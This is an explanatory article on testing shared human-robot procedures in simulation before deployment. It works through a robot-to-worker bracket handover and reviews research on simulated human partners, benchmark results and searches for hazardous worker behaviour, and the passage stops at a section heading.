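# Testing joint human-machine procedures in simulation before deploying embodied AI

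## What a joint procedure is and what a rehearsal tests

Robots, automated vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world often follow procedures they share with people. For example, a robot arm hands a part to an assembly worker, a driver resumes control of an automated car (a take-over), or a surgical team detaches a robot from a patient in an emergency. Before anyone relies on such a procedure, its designers can rehearse it, which means carrying it out in simulation to find its failures. A rehearsal may use computer programs in place of people, volunteers in a virtual workplace, or a whole team gathered around the real machine.

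The machines are embodied AI agents, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), a paper on a congress of vehicle engineers, lists warehouse robots, adaptive factory arms, inspection drones and assistive hospital robots as common examples. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, contrast such systems with "virtual" AI and include physical harm among the risks of having a body. However, some of the most useful evidence on joint procedures comes from surgical robots that a surgeon steers by hand and from aircraft with conventional automation. These machines have little or no autonomy, so the evidence applies to procedures and simulators much more than to AI.

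### A robot passes a part to a worker

A joint procedure is a sequence of steps divided between people and a machine, with the signals, timing and fallback actions that connect them. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for people who act jointly: they must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share. The paper also notes that organisations with high staff turnover use explicit procedures to make up for missing shared experience. A worker and a newly installed robot similarly have little shared experience to rely on.

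In this example, a robot arm on an assembly line passes a two-kilogram steel bracket to a worker, who bolts it to a frame. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | Signal that starts the step | Longest wait | If the wait runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for a bracket | Worker | The previous frame is finished | Robot waits without limit | The arm stays parked |
| 2. Fetch and present | Robot | The worker presses a button | Worker waits 15 seconds for the arm | The worker presses again |
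| 3. Take hold | Worker | The arm stops and a light turns amber | Robot waits 10 seconds for a touch | The arm takes the bracket back to the tray |
| 4. Release | Robot | A firm pull on the bracket; the light turns green and the gripper opens | Robot waits 3 seconds after the first touch for the pull | The gripper opens anyway |
| 5. Withdraw | Robot | The gripper is empty | Worker stands still for 2 seconds | The worker presses stop |

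For steps 3 and 4, the worker has a printed instruction to rest a hand on the bracket at amber and take its weight at green. The nominal behaviour is what the person is meant to do under the procedure.

The worker and the shift supervisor can each abort the procedure with their own stop button, and the robot stops itself when its wrist sensor registers a force above a set limit. After any stop, the arm freezes with the gripper shut. The worker lets go, steps back and presses reset. The arm then returns the bracket to the tray, and the procedure begins again at step 1. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis, points out that giving several people the power to abort avoids the delay of going through a chain of command, but that each person may assume somebody else will act.

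*Object Handovers*, a review of the robotics literature by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020), describes how two people use gaze, speech and the pose of an arm to settle what changes hands, when and where. In the factory, the worker and the machine have to use a button and a light to coordinate passing the bracket.

The amount of coordination a joint procedure needs depends on how closely the robot and worker interact. *Virtual Reality for Safe Testing and Development in Collaborative Robotics* (Bermúdez i Badia, Silva and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an industry scale with five levels: a fenced cell, coexistence without a fence, sequential work in a common space, simultaneous work on one part, and a robot that responds in real time to the worker's movements. A fence removes most of the need for coordination. The bracket handover is at the third level until the worker touches the bracket,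 then comes close to the fourth for a few seconds.

### How a correct robot and a correct worker drop the bracket

The procedure in the table has a fault. The light turns green only when the robot registers a firm pull, but the worker, following the instruction, pulls only when the light is green. So the worker rests a hand on the bracket, and both wait. After three seconds the gripper opens, and the two-kilogram steel bracket falls on someone's foot.

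The robot has met its specification and the worker has followed the instruction exactly, so neither has departed from nominal behaviour. A careful engineer might well add the three-second timeout, because a gripper that holds on too long can pull the person along with the object, a danger that Ortenzi and colleagues list alongside dropping the object. But they also report that in handovers between people, the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver controls the timing. The timeout takes that control away from the worker, who cannot tell this from the printed instruction.

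Testing the robot and the worker separately would miss the fault. The robot passes a bench test in which a rig pulls at the bracket, the light turns green and the gripper opens. The worker passes a classroom test by taking the weight after an instructor switches the light to green by hand. Leveson and Thomas argue that testing parts separately works only if each part behaves alone as it does in the whole and no feedback loop connects them. Here the light depends on the pull and the pull depends on the light, but each separate test breaks that loop because the rig or the instructor supplies the input that should come from the other side.

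Leveson and Thomas collect accidents in which no component failed. In one, an airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Software that prevents the thrust reversers from deploying in flight therefore kept them shut. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated forwards and eventually hit a highway embankment.

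### Seven classes of failure

Seven classes are enough to sort what can go wrong in the handover, though one mishap may belong to several of them.

- Step order: the worker grabs the bracket before the arm has stopped.
- Timing: the gripper opens after three seconds while the worker is still waiting for green.
- Misread intention or machine state: the worker brushes the bracket while reaching for a wrench, and the robot's software classes the contact as a pull; or the worker, with the sun on the lamp, takes amber for green.
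- Contention for space or objects: the worker leans across the handover point to pick up a bolt just as the arm arrives there.
- Recovery after interruption: after a stop, the worker expects the handover to resume where it left off and keeps a hand on the bracket while pressing reset, and the arm sets off for the tray.
- Physical contact: the worker turns away with the bracket before the gripper has let go, and wrenches a wrist.
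- Overload of the people involved: the worker serves two arms, and both lights turn amber while the supervisor is asking a question.

A designer can find some of these on paper. Leveson and Thomas give four ways a command can be unsafe: it is missing, it comes when it should not, it comes too early, too late or out of order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. By checking "open the gripper" against this list, the designer finds that the robot could release the bracket when no hand is on it, or never release it. Overload is harder to find this way because each command may be right even when there are too many of them.

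Misreading the machine's state deserves particular care because a smoothly running machine can make the misreading worse. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for uneven lift from ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The pilots learn of the problem when the automation nears its limits, and may then take over too late or unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues add that such alarms tend to come too early or too late.

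### What sets a rehearsal apart from other tests and from training

People easily confuse the different purposes a simulator can serve, which differ in what the user holds fixed and what can change. A component test checks one part, such as the gripper, against its own specification. Operator training treats the procedure as settled and aims to improve the operator's performance, so if a trainee drops the bracket, the instructor corrects the trainee. A rehearsal tests the procedure itself, so the same drop counts as evidence against the procedure until someone finds another cause.

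A policy is the program, often learned, that chooses a robot's actions from what it observes. Developers commonly train a policy by improving it over many simulated attempts, whereas a rehearsal tests the policy without changing it. If the rehearsal uses the same simulated worker as the training, a pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy may have adapted to that worker's habits.

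Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property in every state the model allows. It would catch the circular wait in step 4 if the model included both the robot's rule and the worker's instruction. It would miss the worker who brushes the bracket while reaching for a wrench, unless the modeller had thought of that case. A rehearsal covers only the runs that somebody carries out, but rehearsing with real people can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to model. Rehearsal is a form of falsification, the search for a case that violates a safety requirement, so it can prove that a procedure has a fault but not that it is safe.

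A rehearsal also does not need a digital twin. ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2021), the international standard for digital twins in manufacturing, defines a twin as a fit-for-purpose digital representation of an observable element of the factory, including personnel as well as equipment, "with synchronization between the element and its digital representation". A virtual arm on which engineers try out the handover before the real one arrives is therefore a simulation. It becomes a twin when data from the installed arm keep it up to date. Vendors and researchers also use the term more loosely, for almost any detailed virtual model. Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues, for example, apply it to virtual models of commercial robots.

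### Four arrangements and what each leaves real

The cheapest arrangement pairs a simulated machine with simulated people. Both act at the same time in a shared virtual environment, a simulated space that can hold machines and people, real or simulated. The worker is played by a simulated partner, a program that follows a script, a planner or learned behaviour, so the quality of the worker's behaviour depends on that program. No one can get hurt, and the designers can repeat the handover thousands of times with slightly different delays. The logic of the procedure is still real. The robot's own control software can be real too if the engineers do the extra work, since Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues note that one control framework can drive both the virtual and the real robot.

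In the second arrangement, called human-in-the-loop simulation, a real person interacts with the simulated machine, usually through a virtual-reality headset. The person's perception, decisions and movements are real, and so is the confusion over a light that stays amber. The designers can also safely place someone within reach of a fast-moving arm. However, the bracket has no weight unless special equipment simulates it, and the person knows that the arm cannot hit them.

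In the third arrangement, the machine is real and its surroundings, or the patient, are simulated. The factory version might use the actual arm in an empty hall, with a foam bracket and a mock frame. Surgical teams practise emergency undocking, the rapid removal of a robot from the patient, with a real robot and a mannequin. The equipment has its real reach, noise and awkward cables, and the team members have to talk to one another and get out of one another's way. The rehearsal lacks real consequences, and often the pressure of a normal working day.

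The last form of rehearsal is a supervised trial in the real workplace, with real brackets and production targets. It differs from ordinary work only in having an extra person whose sole job is to watch and press stop. It is hardly a simulation, and it marks the point where rehearsal becomes deployment. Because an error can injure someone, the team can run few trials and cannot stage the dangerous cases on purpose.

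The later arrangements do not make the earlier ones unnecessary. The first arrangement would expose the circular wait within minutes if the simulated worker followed the printed instruction, but would hide it if the programmer had written a worker who simply takes hold and pulls. A volunteer in a headset might expose it on the first attempt, or might tug at the bracket out of impatience and never trigger the timeout.

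### Fidelity and validity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches reality in a particular respect. The word means little unless that respect is named, because a simulator can be faithful in one way and poor in another. Physical fidelity concerns forces, sensors and appearance, such as whether the simulated bracket pulls on the hand with the weight of the real one. Functional fidelity concerns how the system responds, such as whether the light turns green after the same delay as on the factory floor. Psychological fidelity concerns what the person perceives and feels, such as whether the worker is as wary of the approaching arm as of a real one. StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes psychological fidelity as an emotional response "as if the experience was real".

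A simulator can have the same hardware as the real machine but respond differently, and people may change their behaviour as a result. A flight simulator at the University of Graz has the same production rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, yet the pedals often break, according to Leveson and Thomas. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software leaves out this dip, so pilots press the brakes harder and longer than they need to.

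The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and its performance in reality. Whether a gap matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, so researchers who work with driving simulators distinguish two kinds of validity. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as reality. For example, workers might take hold 1.2 seconds after the amber light in both the headset and the factory. A simulator has relative validity if it gives the same ordering or direction of effect. Workers might take 1.6 seconds in the headset and 1.2 in the factory, but be slower in both places when the lamp is dim.

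Some of these researchers hold that a simulator needs relative validity but not absolute validity. That seems right for choosing between two lamps. But a designer who wants to know whether three seconds is long enough before the gripper opens needs absolute validity, because a simulator that makes everyone a little faster or slower than they are at work will give the wrong timeout.

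## Simulated people as the robot's partners

The cheapest kind of rehearsal replaces the worker who takes the bracket with a program. Engineers usually build this simulated partner in layers: a body, a stock of movements, a route planner, and a component that selects the next action. Each layer leaves something out, so a rehearsal cannot reveal faults that depend on what is missing.

### How to build a simulated person

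Habitat 3.0 (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) simulates furnished homes in which a robot and a simulated person can tidy up together. The person is based on SMPL-X, a statistical model of the human body that describes a pose by the rotation of the joints and a build by ten numbers. The simulator stores twelve ready-made bodies to save computing time. Each body has a skeleton, which the simulator uses to detect collisions, and a skin, which affects only how the body looks.

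The simulated person's walk comes from one recording in AMASS, a library of motion-capture data, trimmed to a single cycle of left and right steps. A route planner picks a series of points that avoids the furniture. The body turns rigidly towards each point and repeats the walking cycle until it arrives. For reaching, the simulator uses a set of poses computed in advance, with the feet fixed and one hand at various positions around the body. It blends the closest poses as the hand moves in a straight line, then attaches the object to the hand.

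A body like this would be a poor test of the physical side of the bracket handover. The bracket would have no weight and could not slip, so nobody could drop it or wrench a wrist. The worker would never stumble, or lean across the handover point for a bolt. Puig and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit more complex motions, such as sitting down or opening a cabinet. With a route planner that takes the shortest path, the worker would also never turn back for a forgotten wrench.

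For the logic of a joint procedure, the layer that makes the decisions matters most. Designers have four common options:

- A script plays set events when set conditions arise. It can give every robot the same interruption, which makes comparisons fair, but the scripted person does not respond to anything the author did not foresee.
- A planner works out the steps to a goal, often from perfect knowledge of the task. It leaves out forgetting, misreading and changes of mind.
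- A learned policy either imitates recorded people or practises alongside the robot. Imitation tends to break down in situations missing from the recordings, and joint practice can produce habits that no person has.
- A language model reads a text description of the scene and picks the next action from a list. It can follow open-ended instructions, but an action that is not on the list, such as brushing against the bracket by accident, cannot happen.

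Recordings of real workers can make the movements more lifelike. Nassiuma, Hubbard and Goh (2026), in *High-Fidelity Simulation and Digital Twin Framework for Real-Time Adaptive Human–Robot Collaboration*, built a simulated worker for a factory cell from camera recordings of body movement and headset recordings of gaze. They vary these recordings by resampling, which changes details such as the speed of a movement or the length of a glance, and with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed description of the recordings and generates new movements from it. They give no measurement of how closely the results match real workers.

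Nassiuma and colleagues point out a weakness in many earlier models, in which warnings and guidance have no effect on the simulated person. A worker simulated that way would pull at the bracket at the recorded moment whatever the colour of the light, so the circular wait would not show up in the simulation.

### Agents that practise with copies of themselves

The warning about unsuitable practice partners goes back to *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it as often as they can. They trained some agents with copies of themselves (self-play) and others within a population of similar agents. Both types scored very well with agents like themselves and far worse with a program that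 imitated human play.

Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at Go, a two-player contest in which an opponent's mistake can only help. In a cooperative game, the partners share the score, so a mistake by one hurts both. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that picks the branch of a game worth 8 points if its partner then makes the best move. The partner makes the other move, and the pair gets 1 point, the lowest score possible.

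The agents often failed in simple ways. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for a soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually worked only when traffic moved in one particular direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

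Carroll and colleagues imitated human play with behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to output the action that recorded people took in similar situations. They recorded about 16 games per kitchen between pairs of people, split the recordings at random, and trained one clone on each half. They then trained an agent with one clone and tested it with the other. The clones sometimes repeated an action forever, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three timesteps in one place. In two of the five kitchens, the clones played much worse than people.

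The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agents that had practised with a clone beat the others in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the remaining two. The overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned to get good results from a stubborn agent, which the clone could not do.

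They also consider another explanation, that a clone is useful only because it behaves more randomly and so exposes the agent to more situations, in which case its likeness to people would not matter. They think this is unlikely, because agents trained within a population should also be more robust but still did badly. However, they accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

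More varied partners would not be enough if they all tried only to maximise the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so partners trained only to maximise the score never make it. An agent that has practised with them puts the wrong ingredients in the pot and ruins the person's plan. A factory worker may have equally sensible reasons for choosing a slower method.

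### A robot meets unfamiliar partners

Puig and colleagues repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting. A simulated Boston Dynamics Spot robot and a simulated person had to move two objects to target positions in a house the robot had not seen before. The robot could sense where its partner was but had no access to the partner's plan.

One robot practised with a single partner that learned alongside it, and they succeeded together in 98.5% of attempts. When the researchers tested the robot with ten partners, about two-thirds of them unfamiliar, its success rate fell to 50.9%. Another robot practised with a varied set of planned partners, some of which moved one object and some both. It succeeded in 78% of attempts with its training partners and about 72% in the ten-partner test. The variety therefore reduced the robot's success with its training partners but made its success rate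 drop much less in the test.

The 50.9% averages different results with different partners. The robot had learned to fetch one particular object and leave the other to its partner, so the pair did well when a new partner went for the other object and usually failed when both went for the same one. Among the failure classes, this is contention for objects, caused by a misread intention.

Adding practice partners did not help when they all behaved alike. Puig and colleagues trained another robot with eight partners that had each started learning from a different random point. Its success fell from 92.2% to 48.5% because the eight had learned similar habits. A designer who wants varied simulated workers therefore has to check how they behave as well as how many there are.

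Thirty volunteers then took the person's part, controlling the simulated body with a keyboard and mouse. Each did ten rounds alone and ten with each of the two robots, the one trained with a single partner and the one trained with the varied set. Every round succeeded, although tests with simulated partners had suggested that the robot trained with a single partner would fail half the time. People quickly worked out which object a robot was after and changed their own plan or moved out of its way.

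### Did the simulation rank the robots correctly?

Puig and colleagues still conclude that simulation can indicate how policies will rank with real people, which is a claim of relative validity. They base it on how much faster the job went with the robot's help and how much of the work the robot did.

The evidence on speed is weak. An efficiency of 100% means that the robot saves no time. In simulation, the robot trained with one partner scored 106% and the one trained with the varied set scored 102%, but the spreads were about 34 and 15 percentage points, so the four-point gap means little. The order was the same with real people, at 134% and 123%. People needed an average of 937 steps with the first robot and 1,015 with the second, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.053, just above the usual limit of 0.05). Also, with only two robots to rank, guessing would get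 the order right half the time.

The evidence on the division of work is stronger. When working with people, the robot trained with the varied set moved 44% of the objects and the other robot moved 36%, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The two robots ranked in the same order in simulation.

However, a designer choosing between the robots would probably look first at the success rate. In simulation, this was about 20 points higher for the robot trained with the varied set. With people, both robots always succeeded, and the other robot was, if anything, faster. So the simulation ranked the robots correctly on one measure, may have done so on another, and was misleading on success rate, where it had shown the largest difference.

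### Language models in the human role

A language model might be a better stand-in, since it can read instructions and change its plans. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) used one in a benchmark of 100,000 household tasks built on Habitat 3.0. A typical task is to wash the dishes and then put them on the shelves, when only the simulated person can wash them. One copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B directed the person. The robot used either the same model or a much smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the larger model's successful runs.

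Chang and colleagues also recruited 129 people, who performed the tasks alone, in pairs, or with a robot controlled by a language model. The table compares task success with simulated and real partners in both projects. The tests were not identical, so only the large differences are informative.

| Robot | With simulated partners | With real people |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat 3.0, trained with one partner | 51% | 100% |
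| Habitat 3.0, trained with a varied set | 72% | 100% |
| PARTNR, Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 91% |
| PARTNR, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 92% |

Chang and colleagues give much the same explanation for the difference as Puig and colleagues: people adapt to the robot's mistakes, but the language model playing the human cannot recover from them.

People took longer to do the work with a robot than without one. A person working alone needed an average of 3,047 simulation steps, and two people together needed 2,370. A person with a robot needed 3,443 steps if the robot used the small model and 4,268 if it used the large one. The simulation had correctly predicted this slowdown, since two language models working together took 3,295 steps and one alone took 2,519.

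But the simulation overestimated how much the robot would contribute. With a simulated partner, the robot did about 60% of the subtasks. With real people, it did 16% using the large model and 26% using the small one. A company that planned its staffing around the simulated figure would have far too few people.

The simulation also missed a difference between the two robots. They took almost the same number of steps with a simulated partner, but people finished about 800 steps sooner with the small model. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the small model producing decisions 8.6 times faster. A robot's slowness probably matters less when its partner is also a large language model.

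Newer models have done somewhat better on PARTNR, but only with simulated partners. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, among others. In the hardest setting, where each agent plans for itself and has to search for the objects, o3-mini completed 92% of tasks and GPT-4o completed 86%. These figures are not comparable with those of Chang and colleagues, who define completion differently. The number of steps varied enormously from task to task. All the models often misjudged where they were and tried to pick up objects that were out of reach. They could usually recover because the simulator gave them a written explanation of what had gone wrong, which a robot in a real kitchen would not get.

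In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what language models understand about a partner. They first corrected an unrealistic feature of PARTNR, which gave the robot access to everything the simulated person could see. They then ran four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2, on 1,000 tasks with different kinds of information.

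Letting each agent see what its partner was doing reduced wasted effort for every model. Letting them share the locations of objects cut the number of steps by up to 25%. But when each model had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, success fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and information. In some of the correct predictions, the model had only recognised an action already under way.

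In Habitat 3.0, people succeeded partly because they guessed what the robot was going to do. The language-model agents that Szlatincsán and colleagues tested mostly reacted to what they could see and gained nothing from trying to look ahead. If one of these models replaced a volunteer, it would probably still not make the kind of adjustment that helped the trials with people succeed.

### People who help, interrupt or work nearby

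In PARTNR, a command such as "pick up the cup" usually takes care of the movements. A robot arm that shares a table with someone has to control its movements while that person's hands are in the way. Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Bench*, test this with 37 tasks in which an animated person acts while the robot is working. They sort the tasks into four conditions:

- Cueing: the person's behaviour shows the robot what to do. For example, the person drinks from a cup and the robot should refill it.
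- Contribution: the person does part of the job, such as putting one of two shoes in a box.
- Interruption: the person picks up an object that the robot is about to grasp, inspects it and puts it back.
- Co-presence: the person does unrelated work at the same table.

Scripts control the simulated person. In the interruption tasks, the position of the robot's gripper triggers the interruption, so that the person gets in the way at an awkward moment. In the contribution tasks, the person starts at a random time early in the run.

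To measure how much success depends on information about the person, the researchers wrote two expert programs that used the same motion planning and the same exact object positions. One also received the person's pose, the start and end of each event, and the correct next goal. It succeeded in 99% of attempts, and the other in 48%. The table gives their success rates by condition, along with those of π0, the best of four learned policies. π0 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

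| Condition | Expert with full information | Expert without knowledge of human events | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Contribution | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Interruption | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Co-presence | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| All tasks | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

An expert program that had no information about the person's actions performed almost perfectly when the person was merely nearby, but failed almost every time when the person interrupted. A rehearsal in which the simulated worker keeps to their own task would therefore provide very little evidence of what happens when the worker reaches for the same bracket as the robot.

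One task was to place an object in the person's hand, and another was to take a kitchen knife that the person held out. None of the four learned policies succeeded at either handover in 100 attempts.

π0, the most successful policy, was not the safest. It touched the person in 21% of attempts, while ACT, a simpler policy that learns by imitating demonstrations, did so in 10%. ACT also kept a greater distance on average, although it completed only 10% of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues count any collision as a failure, but the success rate does not distinguish an arm that hits someone from one that stops short of the object. ACT failed harmlessly more often. Its low success rate alone does not explain this, since SmolVLA, the least successful of the four policies, had the highest collision rate.

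Habitat 3.0 shows a similar conflict. When Puig and colleagues removed the robot's small moves for turning and backing away, it finished more tasks, partly because it no longer spent time making way for its partner. It also collided with the partner more often. A pass mark based only on task completion could therefore favour the more dangerous robot.

Zhou and colleagues attribute 60% to 66% of the learned policies' failures to poor handling of objects or poor recovery after the person had changed something, and another 22% to 27% to collisions. They separately count mistakes such as choosing the wrong object. The breakdown is approximate, since ACT's collision rate would make collisions about 11% of its failures, well below the stated range. The largest category also combines fumbling a shoe with failing to resume after an interruption. A designer would want to separate these, because only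 the second suggests a fault in the joint procedure.

### From the simulated person to a real one

Zhou and colleagues then tried ACT on a real xArm robot, which had to put objects from a table into a bin. They trained it only on simulated demonstrations and ran 30 trials in each setting. In some trials a real person added an object to the bin, and in others the person picked up or blocked an object the robot needed. The people followed the same general plan as the simulated person, but their exact timing and movements varied.

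A policy trained without people succeeded in 40% of trials when the robot worked alone, 13% when a person helped and none when a person interrupted. Policies trained on the matching simulated human behaviour succeeded in 33% of trials with a helpful person, but still in none with an interrupting person.

The improvement is encouraging, but it amounts to about ten successes instead of four. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.13, so chance could explain the difference. The failure under interruption is harder to dismiss, because interruption was also the hardest condition in simulation for ACT when it had trained without people. In this case, testing with the simulated person revealed a real weakness in the robot, but training with that person did not fix it.

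A second benchmark, *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It uses a language model to write a script for the human role and a separate motion generator to produce the body movements. The simulated person acts as an instructor, a collaborator or an intruder who disrupts the work. The best robot policies succeeded in 53% of attempts with an instructor and 50% with a collaborator, but only 10% with an intruder, even though they still scored perfectly for doing the steps in the right order.

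Liu and colleagues also tested whether their simulated people could help train a real arm. The researchers had 20 real demonstrations for each of three tasks, one for each human role. Adding simulated data raised the average success rate of a policy called GR00T N1.5 from 10% to 43%. As with HARP-Bench, this is evidence that simulated people are useful for training, but it doesn't show whether they predict how a particular robot will do with real people.

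Automatically generated human behaviour has to be filtered. Of 2,000 interactions that Liu and colleagues generated, only 786 passed their checks, which rejected cases where, for example, the person's body passed through an object or events did not follow the script's order. Such checks are needed to remove physically impossible interactions, which are useless for testing. But a worker who grabs the bracket before the arm has stopped also departs from the expected order. A designer who uses the same filter for a rehearsal has to make sure it removes impossible behaviour without also removing human error.

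In both benchmarks, the interruptions follow a script or preset schedule rather than coming from a deliberate search for the most dangerous thing a person could do.

### Checking the simulated partner

Designers can compare a simulated partner with people before relying on it. Carroll and colleagues measured how well different programs predicted what people did when playing with an agent. The clones predicted human actions reasonably well, but the self-play agents did so poorly. This helps explain why self-play agents made bad teammates, since each in effect acted as if its human partner were a copy of itself.

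A clone that predicts people's moves well on average can still be an unrealistic partner. It always follows the same policy, while a person who has collided with the robot twice will try something else the third time. The clone can therefore mispredict the few moves that decide whether the team recovers, even if it predicts most ordinary moves correctly.

Researchers who work with Overcooked still test their agents on people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used 25 volunteers because it is hard to predict how people will adapt to their partners. In one kitchen, only the agent trained to handle a range of playing habits scored better with people than an expert human partner did. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes a similar test with 40 people, limited to the most complex kitchens. *Unifying Partner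 and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested its agents with behaviour clones and then with 73 people, each of whom played with all six agents in random order.

These studies mainly test which agent is the better teammate. Validating a simulated partner would require measuring how often it leads to the same decision as a real person would, and few of the studies are large enough for that. Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR each compared two robots working with real people. General measures of agreement between simulation and reality exist, but two cases are too few for them to be informative.

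For the bracket handover, the designers could record how long real workers wait at the amber light, how many pull before it turns green, and what they do after a failed attempt. They could then compare the simulated worker's behavior with these records. If its waiting times and early pulls match but it always repeats the same action after a failure, it may be good enough to test a single handover but not a whole shift.

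Although people did better than simulated partners in Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR, a simulated result should not be treated as a cautious estimate for a procedure in which someone can get hurt. The volunteers sat at a screen, had time to learn how the robot behaved, and could bump into it without harm. The worker at the assembly line has three seconds and can get hurt on the first attempt. Adaptation can also hide a fault. If experienced workers learn to tug at the bracket before the light changes, the handovers will succeed, but the printed instruction will still be wrong for the next person who follows it.

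## Searching for human behaviour that breaks a procedure

A simulated worker who always follows the printed instruction is enough to expose the circular wait in the bracket handover, but will never grab the bracket before the arm has stopped or walk behind the robot to fetch a dropped bolt. Simulating only nominal behaviour misses every hazard that begins with a mistake, a shortcut or an unusual walking speed.

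Simulating everything a worker might do would take far too long. Some researchers therefore use an algorithm to search for behaviour that leads to danger. It chooses which behaviour to simulate next based on how dangerous the earlier runs were.

### A cell with a worker, a robot arm and a mobile robot

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) defines the problem by a simulation model, a start state, a set of worker behaviours and a set of unsafe states. The search succeeds when it finds a behaviour that takes the model from the start state to an unsafe one.

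The designer has to supply all four, and the choice of unsafe states limits what the search can find. These searches usually count only collisions between the person and the robot. Such a search would pass the bracket handover, because a bracket falling on someone's foot is not a collision with the robot. The designer would have to add another unsafe state, such as "gripper open while nobody is carrying the bracket's weight".

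Huck, Ledermann and Kröger use the example of a worker who shares a cell with a robot arm and a mobile robot. The worker has four possible actions at each of six steps, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Most of these make no sense, because one action often depends on another. Huck's doctoral dissertation, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (2024), gives the example of a worker who can put a part in front of the robot only after picking it up. In the first example, workflow rules reduce the 4,096 sequences to 266, about 6.5% of the total.

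Simulating each of the 266 sequences once would be easy, but the same sequence can be safe when the person walks slowly and dangerous when they walk fast, because the robot needs time to stop. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) needed about 30 minutes for 500 runs of a similar cell, or 3.6 seconds per run. Suppose the designer wants to try ten walking speeds and a ten-by-ten grid of places to put the part down. Each sequence then has 1,000 variants, so at that rate the 266 sequences would take 11 days and all 4,096 would take more than five months. Each further position in the sequence would multiply the 4,096 by four.

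### Error distance

To decide which sequences deserve attention, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger measure how far each one departs from nominal behaviour. They use four basic errors:

- Insertion: the worker adds an action.
- Omission: the worker leaves one out.
- Substitution: the worker does something else instead.
- Reversal: the worker swaps two consecutive actions.

The error distance is the smallest number of basic errors that turns the nominal sequence into the one under test. In the bracket handover, for example, the nominal sequence is that the worker presses the button, takes hold, pulls, stands still and bolts the bracket to the frame. Suppose a distracted worker presses the button, takes hold, presses the button again, pulls and starts bolting. The worker has made two errors, inserting a second press and omitting standing still. No single error would produce this sequence, so the error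 distance is 2.

The search prioritizes sequences with a small error distance, on the assumption that people are more likely to make one mistake than four.

### The risk score and the two stages of the search

A search that only recorded whether someone got hurt would have nothing to guide it until the first accident. The risk score therefore also rewards near misses. Huck sets it out in three cases, where *d* is the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest part of the person's body:

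| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| The robot is still or slower than a set speed | 0 |
| The robot is faster than that speed but not touching the person | e⁻ᵈ |
| The robot is faster than that speed and touching the person | 1 + estimated force ÷ permitted force |

A fast arm one metre away scores 0.37, and one ten centimetres away scores 0.90. A collision at half the permitted force scores 1.5, and one at twice the permitted force scores 3. Any contact with a fast-moving robot therefore scores higher than any near miss. The permitted force depends on the body part and is much lower for the face than for the hand. The simulator calculates the score at every time step and keeps the highest value of the run.

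The search first explores different sequences of worker actions. It then adjusts details of how the worker carries them out, such as how fast the worker walks and where they place a part, to raise the risk score.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger compared the guided search with a random search. With 500 simulation runs, a version that ranked candidates strictly by risk found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, and the random search found 26.7. With 300 runs, there was practically no difference (16.9 for the guided search and 17.2 for the random search). The guided search's sequences were somewhat closer to nominal behaviour, with an average error distance of 2.6, compared with 3.0 for the random search.

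The guided search needed a fairly large budget before it found more hazards, and even then its advantage was moderate. The researchers had planted the safety flaws in the cell themselves. This was a sensible way to test the search because they could check its findings against known faults, but it doesn't show how well the search would find a flaw that nobody had thought of.

### Virtual adversarial humans

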